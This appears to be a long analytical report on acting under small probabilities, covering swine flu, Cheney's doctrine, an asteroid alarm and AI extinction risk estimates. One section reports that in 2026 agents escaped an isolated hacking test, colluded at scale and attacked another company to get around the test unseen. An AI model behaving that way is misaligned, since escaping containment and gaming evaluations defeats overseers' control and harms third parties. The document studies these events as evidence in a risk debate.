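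The government asked two Harvard professors to find out how it had reached its decision. Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, interviewed the participants and found that most members of the expert committee that met on 10 March had privately put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2% and 20%. They did not argue about these numbers at the meeting, because they regarded them as personal judgments rather than science. The warning then changed as it moved up through the government:

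| Date in 1976 | Who | How they put it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Most committee members, privately | a 2 to 20% chance of a pandemic |
| 13 March | David Sencer, head of the Center for Disease Control | "a strong possibility" of widespread swine flu |
| 15 March | David Mathews, the health secretary, to the budget director | the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |
| 24 March | President Ford, to the public | "a very real possibility" of an epidemic |

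Mathews had also merged the question of whether the virus would spread with the question of whether it would be as deadly as the one in 1918. Few of the experts expected it to be severe. If the chance of spread was 2% and the chance that a spreading virus would be that deadly was also 2%, the chance of another pandemic like 1918's was 1 in 2,500. If both chances were 20%, it was 1 in 25.

When Mathews asked for the probability, an official told him that it was unknown. Mathews later explained that he'd had to assume it was "greater than zero" and that this was "enough for action if you know in time". He thought no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the chance had looked too low to bother with. This is almost a pure form of the nonzero-chance argument. His assistant secretary for health, Theodore Cooper, also declined to give a number, except that he once offered "one to 99",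 which ruled out almost nothing if he meant percentages.

Ford assembled a group of outside scientists, called for a show of hands and then asked for objections, but nobody spoke. One person present later regretted not saying that the government should wait until it was sure the threat was real. Ford announced that day that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone in the country.

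The vaccinations began on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never came. The government suspended the programme on 16 December because some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and is sometimes fatal. Later studies put the extra risk at roughly 1 case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 cases in total.

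The decision in March may still have been right. Suppose that vaccinating 40 million people would have prevented 20,000 deaths in a pandemic, and that 400 cases of the syndrome are as bad as 100 deaths. Ignoring cost, the vaccinations were worth giving if the chance of a pandemic was above 1 in 200. Even the experts' lowest private estimate was four times that. But each month without another outbreak was a reason to lower the estimate, and nobody had decided how low it would have to fall before vaccination stopped.

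In March, Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the committee, had asked at what point officials should stop preparing to vaccinate everyone and store the vaccine instead. According to a journalist who was there, nobody answered. Sencer's staff had already rejected storing it. A vaccine takes two weeks to work, and they thought air travellers would spread the virus across the country before most people were protected.

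This was a serious objection to waiting for a second outbreak, but it wasn't a reason to settle everything in March. The manufacturers needed an order quickly because they grew the vaccine in eggs and had to arrange their supplies, but nobody would be injected for months. Neustadt and Fineberg fault the officials for deciding more than they had to and for making no plans to reconsider.

### One percent treated as a certainty

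Dick Cheney, Ford's chief of staff, attended the meeting on 22 March 1976 at which Ford reviewed the swine flu plan. In 2001, when Cheney was vice president, intelligence officers learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were certain.

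Taken literally, Cheney's rule is a bad one. It treats small chances as certainties, the opposite of small-probability discounting, which treats them as zero. If a bomb would kill 100,000 people, a 1% chance of it is an expected loss of 1,000 lives. An official who treats the attack as certain will accept a response that kills up to 100,000 people to prevent it. He also can't rank threats by likelihood, because he responds to a 1% chance as he would to a 60% chance. And if the response itself has a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war, he should treat that war as certain too.

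A more charitable reading is that Cheney wanted officials to investigate as urgently as if they knew the report was true. Investigators detained and questioned two of the scientists. That was a sensible response to a 1% chance of a nuclear attack, because it required few resources and could change the estimate.

Critics have connected the doctrine to the invasion of Iraq in March 2003. United Nations inspectors had been searching the country for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons since November 2002 and had found no stockpiles. The invading forces found none either, and the war killed more than 100,000 people. But the invasion is a doubtful example of acting on a small chance, because Cheney had said publicly in August 2002 that there was no doubt Iraq had such weapons. Like Mathews in his letter about the flu, he stated a possibility as a certainty when arguing for action. An official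 who has decided to respond as if something were certain also has less reason to keep asking how likely it is.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers had agreed how to respond to a 1% chance of an asteroid impact before they found an asteroid that posed one. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide group of observers and modellers, issues a warning when an object more than about 10 metres wide has more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth.

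A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych 2025), a review for NASA, reports that the first estimates gave it about a 0.05% chance of hitting the Earth in December 2032. The estimate passed 1% a month later, and on 29 January the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) sent out *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), which put the chance at 1.3%. The asteroid was probably 40 to 90 metres across, and at the upper end of that range its blast could do damage up to 50 kilometres away.

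The same notice forecast that by April the chance of impact might rise to a couple of tens of percent, but was more likely to fall back below 1%. In less than a month, the chance more than doubled and then fell below 1%. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gives 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, and 1.5% a day later. The figure was 0.004% by 24 February, when IAWN issued its *Final Notification* (2025).

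The European Space Agency explained at the time that the chance rose because the region where the asteroid might be was shrinking, so the Earth took up more of it (ESA, 2025). Astronomers had not found signs of a collision course. Suppose the asteroid could be anywhere along a line a million kilometres long, and the Earth lies on that line. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a collision is about 1.3%. If new observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance is 3.1%. Once the line no longer reaches the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing.

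If the estimates are sound, a 1.3% chance can rise to 20% in at most 6.5% of cases, because a fifth of the asteroids that reached 20% would hit, and a fifth of 6.5% is 1.3%. A rise from 1.3% to 3.1% can happen in up to 42% of cases. Astronomers therefore had good reason to expect the rise that made headlines in February 2025, and they had warned governments about it.

Officials responded mostly by observing the asteroid. By May 2025, at least 63 observatories and other facilities had contributed more than 500 observations, according to Borzych, and the James Webb Space Telescope had narrowed the asteroid's width to about 60 metres. Nobody had to launch a spacecraft or evacuate a city. The agreed procedure required the network to send a new notice if the chance of impact fell below 1%, and the network kept watching for a few days to confirm the drop before sending it.

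The asteroid still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon in 2032 when it became too faint to follow. Most people assumed that nobody would see it again until 2028, but astronomers found two brief opportunities to observe it with the Webb telescope in February 2026. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) announced that it would miss the Moon by more than 20,000 kilometres, and the result has since appeared in a scientific journal. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) reports that the researchers also considered a 10-metre asteroid on the same path. Webb, unlike ground-based telescopes, could rule out an Earth impact before such an object became too faint to detect.

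These alarms will become more common. Borzych expects two new instruments to find about ten times as many nearby asteroids as astronomers can find now. If the network notified governments whenever the chance of impact reached 0.05%, officials would soon stop reading the notices.

### The odds regulators work with

Agencies that deal with familiar dangers also set thresholds in advance, usually much lower ones. The US Food and Drug Administration allows traces of a cancer-causing animal drug in meat if they raise a person's lifetime risk of cancer by no more than one in a million. Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally asks for no further precautions when a person's annual risk of being killed by a hazard is below one in a million.

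These two thresholds sound alike but differ by a factor of about 80, because the American one covers a lifetime and the British one a single year. Exposing everyone in the United States at the American limit would cause four or five extra cancers a year, while exposing everyone in Britain at the British limit would cause about 70 deaths a year.

Neither threshold was designed for a catastrophe that would kill everyone at once. A regulator can call a risk negligible for each person because the deaths would be few and scattered. If 8 billion people share a single one-in-a-million chance of dying together, the expected number of deaths is the same as if each ran that risk separately, but if the shared catastrophe happened, nobody would be left to learn from it. The British agency has a separate limit for large accidents. It considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable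 if the chance is more than 1 in 5,000 per year, even if the chance for each individual is small.

Aviation regulators set a much lower limit, requiring that any failure likely to destroy an airliner and kill most of the people aboard happen less than once in a billion flight hours. They derived that figure from the accident record. Serious accidents used to occur about once in a million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems, a rate of about one in 10 million hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft might have about a hundred different faults of this kind, and divided that rate among them.

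The regulators decided how much danger to accept in total before they split it up, so they have already counted even a one-in-a-billion fault towards that total. This is a practical answer to a problem that troubles philosophers who would ignore small probabilities, which is that anyone can split a danger into pieces too small to count.

Confirming such a figure by flying the aircraft would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, so engineers calculate it instead, often from the chance that several independent parts fail at once. The calculation can leave out important risks. Boeing fitted its 737 MAX with software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In its safety analysis, Boeing rated a malfunction of this software as less than catastrophic, so the one-in-a-billion standard did not apply. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

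Flying is extremely safe even with such failures, and people take many other everyday precautions against unlikely harms. Lewis argues from this that nobody should dismiss a risk of one in a million or more as a Pascal's mugging. His other examples include bridges and buildings, which collapse perhaps once in a million years of use. He also estimates that stepping into a British road once without looking carries a risk of serious injury of roughly 8 in a million.

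Each precaution makes even less difference than these figures suggest. An inspector who skips one check will almost certainly not cause a collapse, but the check is still worth doing. People admire careful inspectors and don't accuse them of falling for a trick.

The examples support Lewis's view that a one-in-a-million chance is not too small to consider. They give less support to a single expensive gamble on such a chance, because inspectors make thousands of checks on thousands of bridges, and the benefits add up to a countable number of lives saved. Lewis acknowledges that society may spend too much on some of these precautions, but he argues that people should then correct their calculations instead of ruling out small probabilities in principle.

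### What the better decisions had in common

The physicists and the astronomers could both learn more before they had to decide. The physicists knew from theory what to calculate, and more observations were bound to narrow the range of paths the asteroid might take. The flu experts could only watch for new cases. They knew that a lack of cases in spring did not rule out a pandemic the following winter, so they could not expect a decisive answer in time.

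Their first step was also larger than it needed to be. A 1% chance of an asteroid impact triggers a letter and more observations, which would be reasonable even if nearly every alarm were false. In a single announcement, Ford committed the government to both making the vaccine and injecting the whole population. Ordering the vaccine without starting injections would still have been expensive (Sencer estimated 100 million dollars), but it would have kept mass vaccination possible without exposing anyone to side effects.

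Alexander's question shows why it helps to set a stopping rule before a programme starts, when officials can say what would change their minds without embarrassing anyone. Once a president has promised a vaccine to every man, woman and child, stopping looks like an admission of failure. The asteroid network could stand down without this problem because its members had agreed beforehand that a chance below 1% would trigger a new notice. Cheney's doctrine, as Suskind reports it, set a threshold for acting but included no rule for stopping.

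Still, a handful of well-known cases can't show that these habits cause good outcomes. Asteroids are easier to predict than flu viruses, so the astronomers may have done better simply because their problem was easier. Luck also matters, since an asteroid with a 3.1% chance of hitting the Earth will miss about 31 times out of 32, however badly officials behave. If swine flu had swept the country in the winter of 1976, people would probably remember Ford as the president who acted in time, although he would have made the same decision on the same evidence.

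The feared disaster also did not happen in any of these cases, which makes precautions look more wasteful than they are. If the atmosphere had ignited, nobody would have survived to record it. A fairer sample would include warnings that officials played down. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while some of its engineers said 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman reported the disagreement after the accident. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing that many would have been about one in a million.

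## Is the case for AI catastrophe an argument of this kind?

The space shuttle flew often enough to show that NASA's engineers had judged the risk of an accident more accurately than its managers had, but no such record can settle the argument about artificial intelligence. People who warn of an AI catastrophe say that companies may build systems more capable than people and fail to control them, and that humanity may then die out or permanently lose its say over the future. Sceptics often dismiss this as a Pascal's wager or a Pascal's mugging.

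Critics who call the case for AI catastrophe an argument from tiny chances can mean several things. Some think the probability is tiny. Some don't care how large the stated probability is, because they think it rests on argument without evidence. Others grant that the danger may be real but doubt that anything one person does will change it. Defenders of the warning often reply by quoting a large probability, which answers only the first objection.

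### Is the probability tiny?

Yudkowsky named Pascal's mugging and also thinks AI is extremely dangerous, so he has had to explain why his argument about AI isn't a Pascal's mugging. In *The Pascal's wager fallacy fallacy*, Yudkowsky (2009) complained that people dismiss gambles with big payoffs as another Pascal's Wager. He argued that a large payoff doesn't make the probability small, and doesn't mean that opposite possibilities will cancel it. One of his examples was cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. In *[SEQ RERUN] The Pascal’s Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, a later discussion of the post, a reader objected that huge payoffs are the problem, because they overwhelm any doubt, but agreed that nobody should dismiss a low probability out of hand if it isn't tiny.

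Yudkowsky repeated the point in a comment that begins *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*. He added in the same discussion that people working to prevent human extinction should not argue from low probabilities of large impacts. He thought some projects had at least a medium chance of helping, so they should be funded first, and that anyone who says the probability can be as small as you like has stopped caring what the world is like. He promised to disown any argument for his institute that gave its work no more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving the world. This is stricter than expected value requires, since a 1 in 2,000 chance of saving 8 billion people saves 4 million lives in expectation.

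People who warn of AI catastrophe mostly give it a much larger probability than the tiny ones this report is about. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, describes interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading AI companies, including Geoffrey Irving, who compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda, who had earlier warned Chau against probabilities like 10⁻²⁰, gave a figure of at least 10% and called that absurdly high.

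In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Ozy Brennan reports asking people in AI safety how likely human extinction is in the next ten years. They said 10%, 20% or 50%, and occasionally 99%. None of them said the chance was one in a sextillion but the stakes made up for it. Brennan notes that people reason about 10% chances all the time. If a library gives away ice cream one day a week and you can't remember which day, you might drop in to check, and nobody would say you had been fooled into acting on an infinitesimal chance. Brennan's own guess is about 1%, roughly the proportion of people with red hair.

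Even rather sceptical forecasters don't give tiny probabilities. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. At 0.38%, the expected loss is about 30 million lives, and the probability is 3,800 times the one-in-a-million level at which Lewis thinks people should stop talking about muggings. A sceptic who thinks the true probability is tiny therefore has to argue for that, as Chau tried to, and can't just point to the size of the stakes.

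### Arguing from possibility anyway

Some people do make Pascalian arguments about the future. Brennan describes one, which holds that because septillions of beings may one day exist, a 1 in 1 sextillion chance of improving their future is the most important thing anyone could pursue. A septillion is 10²⁴ and a sextillion is 10²¹, so that chance would benefit an expected thousand beings for every septillion who exist. Brennan calls this argument silly, but thinks it equally silly to use it as an excuse for dismissing all work on extinction.

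Serious advocates sometimes come close to the same reasoning. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio, a leading AI researcher, answers the charge of Pascal's wager by citing a survey in which AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of catastrophe. But he also says the stakes are so high that even a low-probability event "should rationally demand our attention". This is a good reason for research, which costs little compared with 8 billion lives and may show whether the danger is real. It would not be enough reason to stop building AI unless he could also say how low the probability might be.

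Brennan goes further and says that people should only rush ahead with technologies they know for certain won't cause human extinction. No technology passes that test if we take it literally. Brennan's example of a plainly safe technology is the malaria vaccine, but someone who follows Cromwell's rule can't be entirely certain about that either. Presumably Brennan means that we can be confident enough about vaccines but not about AI. That argument needs some grounds for thinking that AI is more likely than vaccines to cause extinction.

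People who want to build AI quickly also argue from possibilities. Bengio discusses the fear that if Western countries slow down, China could use advanced AI to dominate them. That could happen, but the race itself could also cause a disaster, and we can't decide whether to slow down without estimating how likely each outcome is.

### What the surveys measured

In October 2023, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). One question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

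The organisers repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of about 18%. Of the respondents, 51% put the chance at 10% or more.

Those figures can't simply be multiplied by 8 billion to estimate expected deaths, because the question covered more than extinction. A researcher who expects humanity to survive under the permanent rule of machines would give the same answer as one who expects everyone to die. Wording also matters elsewhere in the survey. Researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the organisers asked about automating every occupation, the date for the same chance was 2098.

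The word "catastrophe" causes similar trouble. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks from AI to have more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. But the examples of a catastrophe included 100 billion dollars in financial losses, which is less than Hurricane Katrina cost. Someone who quotes the 10% figure and then talks about extinction repeats the trick that sceptics should guard against when asked whether a technology might "go badly wrong".

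Only about 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to do so. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered this objection to the earlier survey in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. Around 40% of the respondents had given a probability of at least 10%. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as others, the true share would be about 20%. The same correction would reduce the newer survey's share from 51% to about 26%, so roughly a quarter of the field would still give at least 10%.

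Self-selection can have a much larger effect than that. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered nearly the same question before the discussion started, and their median was about 50%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests that the people who came were probably more worried to begin with. Repeating the question doesn't add much either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 AI models from 33 developers the researchers' question. The models had presumably learned from texts in which people discuss such numbers, so their answer is hardly a separate opinion.

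A quarter of the researchers surveyed in 2024 put the chance at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything and doubts that an outsider can learn much from it. One of his readers replied that people should respond to a 2% chance of extinction much as they would to a 17% chance, by trying to make it far smaller. That is right for research or better testing, since a 2% chance is more than enough to justify either. It is less clear for a long halt to AI development, which might delay cures for diseases that kill millions of people every year.

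### Can anyone justify the numbers?

A survey can show what researchers believe without showing that they have good grounds for it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that nobody has good grounds. They thought a forecaster could persuade a sceptic only with past cases, a theory, or her own record of good judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. People have tried to estimate the risk from AI by comparing it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these comparisons whether anyone can build a superintelligent machine or will lose control of it.

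Astronomers can use theory to estimate the frequency of asteroid impacts larger than any on record, because they have recorded thousands of small ones and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises. Some researchers have tried to predict when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as many calculations as a human brain. Even if that assumption were right, we couldn't use it to work out whether people would stay in control.

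To show that a good record doesn't help either, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, one who always gives the true probability and one who does the same but never goes below 1%. If they answer different sets of questions, the better forecaster would need about 100 million questions under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to have a 95% chance of the better score.

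Those numbers are so high partly because each forecaster has her own run of luck. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only where the true probability was below 1%. A rough calculation with the first scoring rule then gives about 100,000 questions, of which only the thousand or so improbable ones matter. An institute could collect that many over time by asking about rare but ordinary events. But Narayanan and Kapoor also object that skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. For example, we would still want evidence from someone who predicted that aliens would land within a year, even if she had an excellent record on elections.

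Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high as well as unreliable. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. Among those who work on its dangers, giving a high "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI will end humanity, can be a way to show commitment. People also disagree about what the numbers mean. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times lower.

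They argued that a government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation, and that "experts feel that it is 10%" isn't one. They therefore advised governments to reject restrictions on AI development and to choose policies that help even if the danger is negligible. In a longer 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", they argued that AI would change society over decades, as electricity did, and that governments should make society better able to withstand harm instead of planning around a superintelligence.

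A reader of the 2024 essay replied that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restrictions are likely to *increase* the risk of extinction. If nobody can forecast that risk, they can't be confident that restrictions would increase it. He agreed that a policy should be beneficial if the danger is small, but asked why it shouldn't also have to be beneficial if the danger is large. This criticism seems fair. If the case for a ban relies on a survey figure, their argument weakens it, but it doesn't show that leaving AI unrestricted is safer.

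Others defend using numbers while admitting their weakness. In *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, an employee of the forecasting website Metaculus argues that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can check who has been right about AI's progress. Bengio would trust the survey to some extent, much as he trusts economists' long-range predictions, but not as the only basis for policy. He would add plain arguments, such as that nobody yet knows how to make a smarter-than-human machine behave as its developers intend.

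Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, thinks a single probability conceals how much the expert doesn't know. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star and at most four do, so the probability of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Lohn calls the lower bound the Belief in a star and the upper bound the Plausibility. If asked for a single probability, you might reasonably say 1/3, the proportion of stars among the sides you have seen.

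Lohn then divides an expert's opinion into certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Here are two experts who would both report a probability of 25%:

| | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorant | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Poorly informed expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 |

In both rows, a quarter of the expert's evidence points to catastrophe, but the poorly informed expert has hardly any evidence. An official should want to know which expert she is listening to. But the 0.997 alone shouldn't alarm her, because a danger that nobody has investigated is always highly plausible in this sense, as polywater would have been before chemists examined it.

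The commentary in Homeland Security News Wire on AI and nuclear weapons similarly complains that once extinction appears on one side of the calculation, almost any burden on the other looks tolerable, although the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. It recommends separately assessing what AI systems have been shown to do, how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. That is good advice, but the physicists who checked whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the air had equations for the gain and loss of energy. Nobody has comparable equations for an AI system's goals, so demanding that kind of proof before acting would in practice mean waiting.

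### What the incidents of 2026 add

In July 2026, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves) got out of an isolated test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to Smartmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test worked and get around it. The researchers running the test hadn't known what was happening, and other companies soon disclosed similar incidents, according to Insider.gr's Greek account of Bloomberg's coverage.

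This is real evidence for what had been partly conjecture, that many AI agents will work together to do something their makers never authorised. But for a catastrophe to happen, the agents would also have to be able to cause enormous harm, go on to cause it, and defeat people's attempts to stop them.

If someone thought there was a 50% chance that agents would ever do what these ones did, learning that they have doubles her probability of catastrophe, as long as her estimates for the later steps stay the same. It might rise from 5% to 10%, or from one in a million to two in a million. The incident alone therefore can't bring a sceptic and a worried researcher into agreement, because they mostly disagree about the later steps.

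She may have reason to change those estimates too. A leading company lost track of its own agents, which makes a later and worse loss of control somewhat more believable. But nobody died, and the agents attacked a company to do better on a test, not to take over the world.

titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, explains why present-day data can take us only so far. If someone extrapolated from the number of deaths that AI has caused up to now, she would probably get a very low chance of extinction. But she would have estimated the danger from today's systems, while the warnings concern systems that don't exist yet. The same limitation applies to evidence that looks alarming. Lohn mentions an analysis in which AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. It doesn't tell us how far a real president would follow a machine's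 advice.

Some of the missing evidence would have to come from outside AI research. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, breaks a risk into the chance of a hazard, the value of what is exposed to it, and how vulnerable that is. If AI helps somebody design a virus that kills everyone, the direct hazard is the virus. Whether such a virus is possible is a question for biologists, and AI researchers haven't answered it. Benthall would therefore spend more on public health, which would help no matter who designed the virus. His point has less force when the feared hazard is an AI system that acts for itself, though he would want social scientists to study how easily anyone could dominate humanity.

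Some recent warnings are specific enough to check, unlike what the mugger told Pascal. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, raised the possibility that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". If several years pass and nothing of the kind happens, that will be some evidence against such warnings, though weaker evidence against Amodei's, since he said only that it could happen.

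So the case for AI catastrophe has some evidence behind it, but the evidence doesn't yet support any particular probability. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, is right that Hubinger's 10% sounds more scientific than it is. (She also says he was talking about 2030, but he had said "within the next decade".) His figure is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, but that doesn't mean the true probability is tiny.

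### High risk, small difference

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Their support does not mean they could bring this about.

A story from an online forum illustrates why this matters. God will toss a fair coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley says he will make it land heads if you give him your wallet. You protest that this is a Pascal's mugging. He answers that it can't be, because the chance of everyone going to hell is 50%.

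His answer is no reason to pay. The danger is large, but the chance that paying will affect the coin is tiny. In the terms of premise 4, p is one half, but the difference that paying makes, p − q, is almost zero. So saying that extinction is 10% likely isn't enough to refute the charge that AI safety work is a Pascal's mugging. A reader of Brennan's essay who works in AI safety likewise said that a typical person's influence on the risk may be vanishingly small, even if the risk is substantial.

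The forum writer thinks the charge fails for a different reason. Almost everyone is within about four introductions of a president or the head of an AI company, so any of us might indirectly influence someone who makes the decisions. This argument is too weak, because the same is true of billions of other people, many of whom want the opposite, and a message passed through four people may not arrive.

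It is better to judge the effort as a whole. Suppose 100,000 people working together could lower the probability of extinction from 10% to 9%. On average, each person would lower it by one in 10 million, which amounts to saving about 800 expected lives. These people are no more victims of Pascal's mugging than a bridge inspector is. Yudkowsky argued similarly that any large project looks like a long shot if we divide it finely enough, and that it is Pascalian only if the *whole* project has a tiny chance of success.

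Yudkowsky was commenting on a calculation that gave an 80% chance that people would eventually build advanced AI, an 80% chance that it would kill us without safeguards, a 40% chance that we would manage to build the safeguards, and a 30% chance that current work would be the reason. Multiplied together, these come to about 8%. He was suspicious of how reasonable the figures looked, but said that people sensibly start companies on odds like that. A critic objected to the 30%. A donor who relies on it must believe that humanity would survive only if her chosen organisation did its work, though others might have done the same work anyway.

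It is uncertain whether a project helps at all, as well as how much of the credit it deserves. Another reader of the forum story observed that many people in AI safety think some of their colleagues' respected projects are making things worse, but disagree about which ones. If a project is as likely to raise the danger as to lower it, its expected effect on the danger is zero, however bad the outlook.

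People with similar views of the danger act in opposite ways. Nanda stays at Google DeepMind because he believes his work there reduces the risk, and says he would leave if he stopped believing that. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Their choices depend on what difference they expect to make, which p(doom) doesn't measure.

It is also not always clear what a forecaster has assumed in giving such a figure. One of Hanania's readers suspected that some optimistic forecasters give low figures because they expect governments to restrict AI. Suppose a forecaster says 2% because she expects governments to act, but would say 10% if she expected them to do nothing. An official who cites her 2% as a reason to do nothing has used the wrong number. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compared this with a large asteroid on course for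 the Earth. If we were certain to deflect it, the chance of an impact would be about zero, but we would still need to deflect it. We can estimate what an asteroid would do if nobody acted, but we can hardly define inaction for AI, because companies work on making their systems obey people simply to make them useful.

The complaint about small differences has much less force for a government. A few companies build the most capable systems, and a treaty or a licensing law would bind all of them. If it worked, it could change the probability of catastrophe by far more than any donor could. It might not work, but that is a separate objection from the one about small differences.

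### Eight million lives

In September 2026 the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, announced a new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. He asked another mathematician, Timothy Gowers, to join its advisory panel. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) gives a short calculation in favour of the project. If mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million.

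The multiplication is correct if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, since a thousandth of 8.3 billion people is 8.3 million. If it means a thousandth of whatever the danger is now, the answer depends on that danger and is always smaller:

| Probability of extinction now | Share of the danger that a cut of 0.1 percentage points removes | Expected lives saved by removing a thousandth of the danger |
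|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 500 | about 4 million |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 830,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10 | 83,000 |
| 0.38% | about 1 in 4 | about 32,000 |

So the starting probability does affect how much someone can achieve. On Irving's view, mathematicians would have to remove only a five-hundredth of the danger to save Gowers's eight million. At the superforecasters' median, they would have to remove about a quarter, which would be hard for a new institute.

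Gowers's calculation depends on premise 4, that the action makes a difference of this size and doesn't create a comparable danger, but he doesn't claim to have shown this. He says he joined the panel because he doesn't know how worried he should be and wants more people to think about it. Tsimerman admits that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably have a far bigger effect, especially in the short term.

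However, the institute would be worth funding even if it lowered the probability of extinction by far less than 0.1%. If it spends 20 million dollars, the same money could have saved 10,000 people from malaria, at Wilkinson's figure of 2,000 dollars per death prevented. The institute would save as many people in expectation by lowering the probability of extinction by about 1 in 830,000. Its supporters could therefore have overestimated its effect by a factor of 800 and still be right to fund it. But they would have to give some reason to expect even that small a reduction, such as evidence that AI companies would use the mathematicians' results, and would not use them mainly to build more dangerous systems sooner.
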